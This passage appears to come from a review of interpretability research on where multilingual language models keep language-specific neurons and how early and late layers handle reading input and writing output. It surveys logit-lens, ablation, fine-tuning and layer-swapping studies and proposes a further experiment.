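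When Lasnier and colleagues applied the unembedding to the output of the strongest language head in Gemma-3-4B, the top tokens for French included "French", "Québec" and the French words *à* and *pour*. For Chinese, many were common Chinese words. But for Swahili, the top tokens began with "Tanzania", "African", "Africa" and "Kenya", and for Portuguese they were mostly English words about Brazil and Portugal. Raising the score of "Tanzania" does not make a model write Swahili, so for these two languages the head's output looks more like a label that later components have to turn into higher scores for tokens in the right language.

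Late feed-forward neurons are good candidates for that job. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied models that answer questions about coloured shapes in images. In a model with 4 billion parameters, replacing the outputs of 16 attention heads with those from a run in another language switched the answer to that language and kept the original concept in 93.0% of cases. When feed-forward blocks 33 to 35 were held fixed, the figure fell to 10.5%. Most of the heads' effect on the output language therefore passed through these three late blocks.

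This is the most direct evidence so far that late neurons convert a language signal into words, although it comes from a narrow task and doesn't identify the neurons responsible. The separation also depends on the model. In a 2-billion-parameter version, the same kind of replacement changed the language but kept the concept in only 23.7% of cases. In 55.7%, it copied the other run's word along with its language.

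### Late changes in Qwen and BLOOM

*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt et al., 2026) used the logit lens to track the output language across layers, assembling the decoded tokens into words and identifying their language. In Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, English dominated until about layer 55, whatever the language of the prompt. Words in the prompt's language became more likely only after that. The similarity between prompts with the same meaning in different languages began to fall at about the same point.

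In BLOOM 7B, by contrast, the lens showed words in the prompt's language up to about layer 10, fewer in the middle, and more again after layer 20. The early words may simply be repeated input tokens, an effect Belrose and colleagues saw in BLOOM. The model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so an input token's vector tends to give that token a high score until the layers change the vector.

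The pattern in the late layers is harder to dismiss because it also appears without the lens. In BLOOM's middle layers, the similarity between English prompts and their translations was between 0.97 and 0.99. In layers 24 to 30, it fell to 0.36 for Arabic and 0.42 for Hindi. Nearly all the neurons that LAPE finds in BLOOM 7B are in this part of the network.

Tamo and colleagues also trained only the last two layers of Qwen3-32B on questions with answers in the right language. On exam prompts with English instructions and a question in another language, the share of answers in the question's language rose from 8% to almost 100%. This shows that the last layers can control the output language. It doesn't prove that they determined it before this training, since late layers can also override a language set by earlier ones.

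### Choosing a script

The choice of language usually settles the script too, but a model can write Hindi in either Devanagari or Latin letters. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov and colleagues looked for the attention heads that make this choice in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the same sentence in both scripts, copied one head's output from one run into the other, and measured the change in

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in \text{native}} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{t \in \text{Latin}} e^{z_t},$$

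where the sums run over all tokens that begin with a Devanagari character or a Latin letter. Softmax uses the same exponentials, so $m$ is the log of the odds that the next token will be in the native script.

Five heads, in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30, accounted for most of the effect towards Devanagari. Copying their outputs at every generated token switched the text from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Copying them only at the first token worked on 36% of them, and the top three heads alone had no effect. The signal apparently has to be repeated at each token. Neurons that helped maintain a script or a language in this way would fire at most positions, as LAPE requires.

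Switching from Devanagari to Latin letters was harder. It succeeded 77% of the time when the researchers patched every token and 4% when they patched only the first. No small group of heads promoted Latin letters. When the researchers silenced the ten strongest heads, 20% of the Devanagari outputs changed to Latin letters, but no Latin output changed to Devanagari. Latin script seems to be the default, as English is the default language.

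These heads are not specific to Hindi. Heads identified using Arabic text could also switch Russian between Cyrillic and Latin letters, so they seem to handle script more than language. Gurgurov and colleagues do not rule out that language-specific neurons supply the signals these heads read, and their experiment does not show which neurons, if any, the heads act through.

### Romanized words before native ones

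Models sometimes represent a word in Latin letters shortly before they write it in another script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) had LLaMA-2 7B translate the French word *porte*, "door", into Hindi as दरवाज़ा (darvāzā). The logit lens showed pieces of the romanized word in layers 20 to 29 before the Devanagari ones.

They then measured how often this happens in the last ten layers of Gemma-2-9B. At each layer, they counted the generated tokens for which a piece of the romanized word had a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared for six of the seven languages tested, including Hindi, Tamil and Georgian, but not for Chinese. Their rate was at most about 1% at the first token of a word and reached about 20% at the last token.

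Most words thus reach the output without a visible romanized stage. The lens may also exaggerate how often romanization occurs. A vector for the sound or spelling of a Hindi word could lie near both the Devanagari and the Latin tokens, and the lens would show the Latin ones if they scored higher.

In a second comparison, the models translated words into the same language in either native or romanized script. The romanized answer became visible one or two layers earlier. Saji and colleagues suggest that the language-specific neurons in the last few layers handle the native script, which would explain why the native-script answer appears later. They did not test those neurons. The romanized tokens may also be easier to predict because their letters are far more common in the training data.

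### Two late patterns in LLaMA-2

These findings may explain the two late patterns in LLaMA-2 70B. The neurons behind the extra rise for French, Spanish and Indonesian in layers 54 to 64 might select one language among several that share an alphabet. The neurons behind the peak for Chinese and Japanese in the last two layers might select the characters of those languages. No study has linked either group of neurons to either function.

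The counts by Tang and colleagues support part of this explanation. Chinese and Japanese have 18% and 16% of their neurons in the last two layers, compared with 7% to 8% for French, Spanish, Indonesian and Vietnamese. But Vietnamese, which also uses Latin letters, has no clear rise in layers 54 to 64, and English has 20% of its neurons in the last two layers, though its total is small. Script alone therefore can't explain both patterns.

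Measuring the neurons' direct effects on token scores would be a better test. Neurons that select a language should raise the scores of many of its tokens by similar amounts, while neurons that select a word or character should raise only a few. Researchers could also run LAPE on LLaMA-2 70B with romanized Japanese, where the final peak should be smaller if it comes from choosing characters.

### Encoders also end in a vocabulary

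Kojima and colleagues argued that encoders have less need than text generators to recover language-specific information. But BERT also predicts words from a vocabulary during training, so if the output vocabulary causes language-specific neurons to cluster in the last layers, encoders like BERT should have that cluster too.

In *A Computational Approach to Language Contact*, Basirat, Namazifard and Baradaran Hemmati (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a 12-layer encoder trained only on Persian. They gave it 1,000 sentences in each of eight other languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and English. The language-specific units were concentrated in layer 2 and the top layers, a pattern much like the one Kojima and colleagues reported for decoders.

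This result fits the vocabulary account but supports it only weakly, for three reasons. The units are the 768 coordinates of each layer's output vector, not feed-forward neurons. Most of them responded to Japanese, and none were specific to English, French, German or Turkish. A tokenizer built for Persian probably replaces much Japanese text with a placeholder for unknown characters, and the units may be responding to that placeholder. ParsBERT also never learned to predict Japanese words, so the units in its top layers that respond to Japanese can hardly be producing them.

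Basirat and colleagues used LAPE to find units specific to a part of speech, a grammatical case or a gender. These were also most common in the early and late layers, so the profile isn't unique to language-specific units. Perhaps individual units in those layers are more selective in general, which would favour the measurement account. In a separate classifier test, information about the input language increased up to about the third layer and then stayed roughly level, even in layers where few units were selective.

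XLM-R is a more relevant encoder because its training covers many languages. Riemenschneider and Frank found that language information rises towards its last layer, as expected if predicting words requires language-specific vectors. Using LAPE to count its language-specific feed-forward neurons would test the vocabulary account more directly.

### One matrix at both ends

BERT, BLOOM and the Gemma models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, a design known as weight tying, while LLaMA-2 and Llama-3.1-8B use two separate matrices. In models with separate matrices, a token's row in one is usually almost perpendicular to its row in the other, according to *Representational Capacity* (2026). Such a model has to move from one set of directions to another even to repeat an input word.

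*Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) found that tying has a drawback at the input end. The study compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After the best linear fit, the tied model's shared matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied model's unembedding and 0.53 with its embedding. Training had shaped the shared matrix mainly for output because the learning signal from the output end was much stronger early on. A tuned lens also predicted the final output less accurately from the tied model's early layers than from the untied model's.

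Existing profiles don't show a larger early cluster in models that tie their input and output embeddings. One could form if the shared embedding suits the output better than the input, because the first layers may then have more conversion to do. BLOOM 7B and Gemma-3-12B, which are tied, have no early cluster under LAPE, and neither does Llama-3.1-8B, which is untied. LLaMA-2, also untied, has a strong one. All four have a late cluster, so tying doesn't seem to determine whether a late cluster forms.

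No published study appears to have tested how tying affects the layer profile. The two OLMo models would allow a first comparison, although their training data differ somewhat and are mostly English. Training a small multilingual model twice, with and without a shared matrix, would give a clearer answer.

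## What happens when neurons or layers are changed

A neuron can respond to French even if the model doesn't need that neuron to read or write French. To test whether the model needs particular neurons, researchers switch them off, force them on or retrain whole layers, and then measure performance. Most of these experiments change neurons throughout the network at once, so they can show that the neurons matter but not why they cluster in the first and last layers. Explaining the clustering would require changing the early and late neurons separately and scoring reading and writing separately.

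### Changing neurons in every layer

Tang and colleagues set the activations of one language's neurons in LLaMA-2 70B to zero, then had the model answer open-ended questions in that language. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. In a second test, they raised the neurons' activations to their average for that language and counted how often the model replied in the language of the question.

| Language | Grade, unchanged | Grade, random neurons off | Grade, own neurons off | Right language, unchanged | Right language, own neurons raised |
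|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 4.18 | 2.46 | 87% | 99% |
| French | 4.19 | 4.22 | 2.50 | 73% | 90% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 3.35 | 2.01 | 81% | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 3.53 | 2.74 | 60% | 97% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 4.42 | 2.84 | 40% | 99% |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 2.99 | 1.84 | 79% | 100% |

The neurons clearly matter, since switching off randomly chosen neurons instead changed no grade by more than 0.26 points. But they are not always specific to one language. Switching off the Spanish neurons lowered the French grade to 2.57, almost as far as switching off the French neurons did.

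A low grade could mean that the model misread the question or that it understood and answered badly. The paper's one printed example suggests that it understood. With the Simplified Chinese neurons turned off, the model still answered the question by describing reaching the summit of Everest, but it used Traditional characters, repeated itself in English and put Latin letters inside the mountain's Chinese name. Raising the neurons' activations mainly tests writing, because the question was already in the right language. Both tests changed every layer, so neither can show what the early or the late neurons contribute.

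Kojima and colleagues also changed units in all layers. They fixed the 1,000 units with the highest AP for a language and the 1,000 with the lowest at their median output on that language, then had each model generate 100 texts without a prompt. On average over six languages, the share of texts in the intended language rose from 9.3% to 88.3% in XGLM-564M and from 12.3% to 92.7% in BLOOM 1.7B. Both groups were needed in some cases. For Chinese in BLOOM, the share was 1% when only the highest-AP units were fixed and 89% when only the lowest-AP units were.

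In LLaMA-2 7B, the average rose only from 14.5% to 35.7%. This may be because 2,000 units are a much smaller share of this larger model, and because LLaMA-2 has a strong tendency to write English when nothing in the prompt calls for another language. When the prompt asked for a translation from English into an unnamed "target language", the same intervention produced the intended language in 58% to 77% of cases, and most of the output was real translation. XGLM, by contrast, often wrote only the word "Deutsch" when its German units were fixed.

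Naming the target language in the prompt mostly overrode the intervention. When asked for German, LLaMA-2 7B wrote French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese in at most 3% of cases, whichever units the researchers fixed. This fits the finding that attention heads carry the name of the target language to the end of the prompt. The exception was a request for Japanese with the Chinese units fixed, when the model wrote Chinese 96% of the time. Fixing the units also lowered translation quality. When the prompt asked for German and the researchers fixed the German units, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 32.8 to 24.4.

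These results depend on how researchers switch a neuron off. *Language Arithmetics* found that setting neurons to zero did not have the required effect in Llama-3.1-8B, so it used −1 instead. Mistral-Nemo needed −2.5. If these values apply to the gate, as in Tang and colleagues' tests, the model never produces them itself, because SiLU's output never falls below about −0.28. Some of the damage could then come from the unnatural values.

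*CRANE* (2026) defines a set of neurons as specific to a language if changing the set harms that language disproportionately. This is a better test of importance than activation alone, but the set can still include neurons from any layer. In the script experiments in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, the neurons that stayed selective after a change of script or word order mattered most for generation, but they can also come from any layer.

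*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* comes closer to testing position. The researchers gave small models an unfinished factual sentence in one language and set another language's LAPE neurons to their typical values for that language. In more than 90% of cases on average, the answer in the second language then became more likely relative to the answer in the first, although this figure counts any increase, however small.

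They also ran the test one layer at a time in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. The effect was strongest in the later layers, peaking at layer 19, and weakest at layer 10. The first few layers had some effect. This supports the view that late neurons help choose the output language. But some layers may have larger effects simply because more of their neurons were selected and changed. The test also measures only the language of the answer, so it doesn't show what the early neurons do when the model reads its input.

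### Switching off one group of layers at a time

Zhao and colleagues did separate the layers. They used versions of Mistral-7B and Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA-2 7B, that were trained to follow instructions. For each language, they used the attention and feed-forward units they had selected with their own test, which was based on switching units off one at a time.

They then switched off equal numbers of units in different groups of layers. The early group was the first eight layers of Vicuna and the first six of Mistral, and the late group was the last two layers of Vicuna and the last three of Mistral. The table gives accuracy on XQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage. "Other" is the average for German, Chinese and Spanish.

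| Units switched off | Vicuna, English | Vicuna, other | Mistral, English | Mistral, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5 | 53.9 | 57.1 | 55.6 |
| Early layers | 56.5 | 46.0 | 56.2 | 48.3 |
| Middle layers | 40.9 | 38.6 | 53.2 | 47.0 |
| Late layers | 57.9 | 52.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 |

The early units affected other languages far more than English, as expected if they help the model read those languages. This is the best published evidence that early language-specific units have a role in understanding. However, the researchers chose the boundaries between groups by their effect on the Chinese part of the same benchmark, which makes a clear result more likely.

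Their tuning runs also leave unclear which early layers matter. In Vicuna, switching off Chinese units lowered Chinese accuracy by 1.6 points when done in the first four layers, 0.4 points in the first six, and 10.6 points in the first eight. In Mistral, the large drop appeared when the number of layers rose from four to six. Yet LAPE finds nearly all of LLaMA-2 7B's early language-specific neurons in the first two layers, where Vicuna seems to lose little. The two tests count different units, so these findings don't contradict each other, but the Vicuna result gives little support to the idea that the cluster in those two layers is essential for reading.

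The middle units are harder to interpret because many of them aren't specific to one language. Switching off Vicuna's Spanish units in the middle layers lowered scores by 28.0 points in English and 27.1 in Spanish. Most of this kind of damage seems to come from switching off attention units. On a common-sense question test, switching off attention units in Vicuna's middle layers lowered English accuracy from 57.8 to 33.7, while switching off feed-forward units there lowered it only to 57.5. Switching off the feed-forward units lowered accuracy in other languages from 39.5 to 37.5. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that feed-forward blocks supply multilingual knowledge, but a two-point drop is weak evidence.

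To test writing, the researchers scored one-sentence summaries of news articles. Switching off the late units lowered the average score for languages other than English from 26.6 to 25.7 in Vicuna and from 25.8 to 24.3 in Mistral. Switching off the language-specific units in all layers, about 0.13% of the total, lowered it to 0.37 and 0.21. The late units alone therefore account for very little of this drop, and the researchers did not run the summary test with only the early or only the middle units off. Summarizing also requires the model to read the article, so even a large drop from switching off the late units would not have shown that they affect writing specifically.

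The late LAPE neurons could still be important even though the late units had a small effect. In LLaMA-2 7B, the late LAPE neurons are spread over roughly the last twelve layers, but Zhao and colleagues' late group covers only the last two, so most of the late cluster would fall in what Zhao and colleagues call the task-solving layers.

They also trained only the selected units, on 400 documents in Vietnamese, Thai, Arabic or Swahili. Average scores rose by 1.7 to 2.9 points, whereas training random units gave no improvement. English improved by 3.5 points, more than any of the four languages, although the training data contained no English. Training the selected units evidently helps, but the result is poor evidence that they belong to one language, because English improved most.

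*Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) used a similar design on models in which each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. It masked the experts that only one language uses, separately in early, middle and late layers, and measured accuracy on MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. MGSM answers are numbers, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well the model writes the language. Each expert is also a group of neurons, which may not be language-specific individually.

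### Neurons that move vectors between languages

In the encode, process, decode account, something must carry vectors from each language's region into a shared one and back. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* proposes that certain feed-forward neurons do this, and looks for them by their output rather than by when they fire. The study covers three 32-layer models (LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B) and four non-English languages (Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian).

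Take Japanese. The researchers averaged the vectors of Japanese sentences at a given layer to find the centre of the Japanese region. For the centre of the shared region, they averaged the vectors of Japanese sentences and their English translations together. This builds in the assumption that the shared region lies towards English. They then scored each neuron by how much closer its output alone brings the residual stream to the chosen centre:

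$$s_n = \text{average over sentences of } \big[\cos(r + a_n w_n,\, c) - \cos(r,\, c)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the vector just before the feed-forward block, $a_n w_n$ is what neuron $n$ adds to it, and $c$ is the centre. If a neuron raises the cosine similarity from 0.60 to 0.61 on average, its score is 0.01. The inbound neurons (Type-1 in the paper) are the 1,000 with the highest scores for the shared centre, and the outbound neurons (Type-2) are the 1,000 with the highest scores for the Japanese centre.

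The search for inbound neurons covered only layers 1 to 20, and the search for outbound neurons only layers 21 to 32, so the general layout, with inbound neurons first and outbound neurons last, is partly an assumption. Within those ranges, inbound neurons were most common in the first layers and again in the middle of the network, and outbound neurons were mostly in the final layer. Scoring both kinds in all 32 layers would show how separate they are.

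In the middle layers, the vectors for a sentence and its translation are normally much more similar than those for two unrelated sentences. Switching off the inbound neurons, about 0.2% of the total, almost removed that difference for Japanese and Korean and shrank it for Dutch and Italian. Switching off random neurons from the same layers had hardly any effect. The researchers tested on sentences they had not used to find the neurons, so the result isn't an accident of the sample. But the search favours neurons that add large vectors, and random neurons mostly add small ones. A fairer control would use neurons that add equally large vectors in other directions.

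The inbound neurons are mostly not language-specific. In LLaMA-3-8B, the language label explained an average of 3% to 5% of the variation in a neuron's activation for Dutch, Korean and Italian, and 16% for Japanese. Languages also shared many of these neurons, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.75 between the Dutch and Italian lists. The study's explanation is that the representations of every language move towards the same place, so the same neurons can move them. This would explain how models such as Llama-3.1-8B bring languages together without an early cluster of language-specific neurons.

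Outbound neurons, which have to move vectors to a different place for each language, were more specific, with averages of 16% to 25%, and 19% to 40% for the 100 highest-scoring ones. Switching off a language's own outbound neurons moved its vectors more than switching off another language's, whereas switching off the inbound neurons of any of the four languages had much the same effect. If the hypothesis is right, it gives a reason for the late cluster to be larger and more consistent than the early one.

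The researchers took factual questions that LLaMA-3-8B had answered fairly well, with an average score of about 0.65 out of 1, and repeated them with the inbound neurons off. The score fell by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean, and by no more than 0.04 with random neurons off. Scores fell least in Japanese and Korean, whose vectors start furthest from English, but they should have fallen most in those languages if the cause were a failure to reach the shared region. The model also produced gibberish in open-ended writing. Both results suggest that some of these neurons are important for language processing in general. Running the questions in English would help to settle this, but the reported scores don't include English.

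When the outbound neurons were switched off, LLaMA-3-8B again produced mostly gibberish, but it sometimes gave a coherent and relevant answer in the wrong language, such as English for an Italian prompt. Across the models, the wrong language tended to be a neighbour of the right one, such as Chinese for Japanese. Such answers are what one would expect if the model had understood the prompt and lost only the ability to return to the original language. The researchers based these observations on reading 50 texts per language, using machine translation for the three languages they don't speak.

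### Teaching a model a new language

Another way to test whether a layer's position matters is to train only some of the layers. Salim and colleagues taught LLaMA-2 7B Javanese and Sundanese while updating only some of its 32 layers. They used 52,000 instructions and answers, translated into each language with Google Translate. They began with the two layers nearest the input and added two more in each new run, until the last run trained the whole model. They did the same from the output end, and then from both ends together.

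The researchers tested single-word translation in both directions to measure comprehension of a language separately from production. Translating from Javanese into a language the model already handles, such as German, tests comprehension of Javanese, and the reverse tests production.

Training the front layers quickly brought translation from Javanese close to the level of full training, while training the rear layers hardly improved it until the trained region reached the front. Training ten rear layers made translation into Javanese highly accurate, but training ten front layers did not improve it. Sundanese followed the same pattern. Training the rear layers also worked less well for sentiment labelling and primary-school exam questions, which depend more on reading than on writing.

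To check that position mattered rather than the number of layers, the researchers trained eight layers in four arrangements. Training the first four and last four layers came close to full training on word translation. Performance fell as the trained layers moved inward, and with the eight central layers the model did about as badly as one with no training. On the wider set of tasks, training the outer quarter of the network came within 2% to 3% of full training.

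The pattern appeared within the first few hundred training steps and was similar with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights. Training the two ends one after the other also worked, but the end trained first lost some of its gains. When the rear layers were trained first, translation into the new language was almost 10% worse, which again suggests that these layers hold most of what the model had learned about writing.

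This experiment shows the division between processing input in the early layers and producing output in the late layers more clearly than any other, but it provides little direct evidence about language-specific neurons. When Salim and colleagues used Tang and colleagues' neuron counts to decide which layers to train, the results were poor, which they attribute to the counts being skewed towards the late layers. Because the early cluster is so narrow, ranking layers by count selects one or two early layers and then mostly late ones. A ranking based on Fisher information, which estimates how strongly the model's predictions depend on each layer's weights, selected layers from both ends and did about as well as the outermost arrangement. The number of selective neurons in a layer is therefore a poor guide to how useful that layer is for learning a language.

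### Whether new languages are learned where old ones are processed

The layers that learn Javanese most easily are not necessarily the ones that process French. The last layers affect token scores most directly, so they may be the easiest place to teach a model any new writing habit, even one unrelated to language. Tamo and colleagues retrained the last two layers of Qwen3-32B, but this also left open whether those layers were already language-specific or just easy to train.

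The rear layers could not make up for front layers that had never learned Javanese, even though the rear layers' attention blocks can draw on every earlier position in the text. This suggests that reading Javanese depends on work that must happen early, such as assembling words from their tokens. Likewise, the front layers could not enable the model to write Javanese, although everything they add to the residual stream can reach the output.

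These failures fit both the encode-process-decode account and the vocabulary account, because the front-layer runs also trained the embedding and the rear-layer runs also trained the unembedding. If the run with eight central layers trained both matrices too, its failure would show that training those matrices isn't enough by itself.

Javanese and Sundanese are also related to each other and to Indonesian, for which LLaMA-2 already has neurons, and the training data used the Latin alphabet. A language in an unfamiliar script might need more of the early layers. Running LAPE on the model before and after training would also help. If Javanese neurons appeared mainly in the first and last layers, that would link the layers where a model learns a language to the layers that contain the neurons selective for it.

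### Swapping layers between models

In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) combined layers from two trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one copy on maths problems in English and the other on general, non-maths instructions in a second language. They then replaced the outer layers of the maths copy with those of the language copy, typically three to five layers at the input end and up to two at the output end. The table gives average accuracy on MGSM.

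| Language | Original model | Language copy | Maths copy | Swapped layers, default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

The swap beat both copies for Swahili and Telugu, the original model's two weakest languages. For Bengali and Japanese, the maths copy did better on average without the swap. Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that the outer layers act as an interface between languages and the rest of the model, based partly on Tang and colleagues' neuron profile.

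Their measurements of which weights had changed complicate that conclusion. Maths training had left the first half of the network largely unchanged, so replacing the first five layers removed little that the maths copy had learned, which helps explain why its maths skills survived. In the language copies, the attention weights of the first and last few layers changed most, while the feed-forward weights hardly changed except in the last few layers. The layers swapped in at the input end therefore contained mostly new attention weights, not new feed-forward neurons.

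The late neurons may not be essential to the method either, since it still worked in settings that took no layers directly from the output end, possibly because a maths answer depends more on understanding the question than on writing well. Swapping the same number of central layers would have been a useful control for position.

### An experiment still to run

No published study appears to have switched off equal numbers of early and late language-specific neurons, one group at a time, and measured the effect on both reading and writing. LLaMA-2 7B would suit this experiment because LAPE finds enough French neurons in both its early and late layers, whereas Llama-3.1-8B has too few early ones. Researchers could choose 200 early and 200 late French neurons, matched for selectivity and for how much they add to the residual stream, and set each group in turn to its neurons' average activations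 on English text. Random neurons from the same layers would serve as a control.

The scores could come from single-word translation, as in Salim and colleagues' experiment. If the early neurons help the model read French, switching them off should mainly harm translation from French into English. If the late neurons help it write French, switching them off should mainly harm translation from English into French. If the early neurons fire on French but have no useful effect, switching them off should harm neither direction.

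Early neurons could also affect writing, because a model that generates more than one token has to read its own earlier tokens. Scoring only the first French token would avoid this problem.

The same experiment could help show whether the early neurons convert French into a form shared across languages or mainly join pieces of words. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has single tokens for some French words and splits others into pieces. Switching the early neurons off should affect the split words most if those neurons mainly join pieces, but should affect both kinds of word about equally if they convert French into a shared form.
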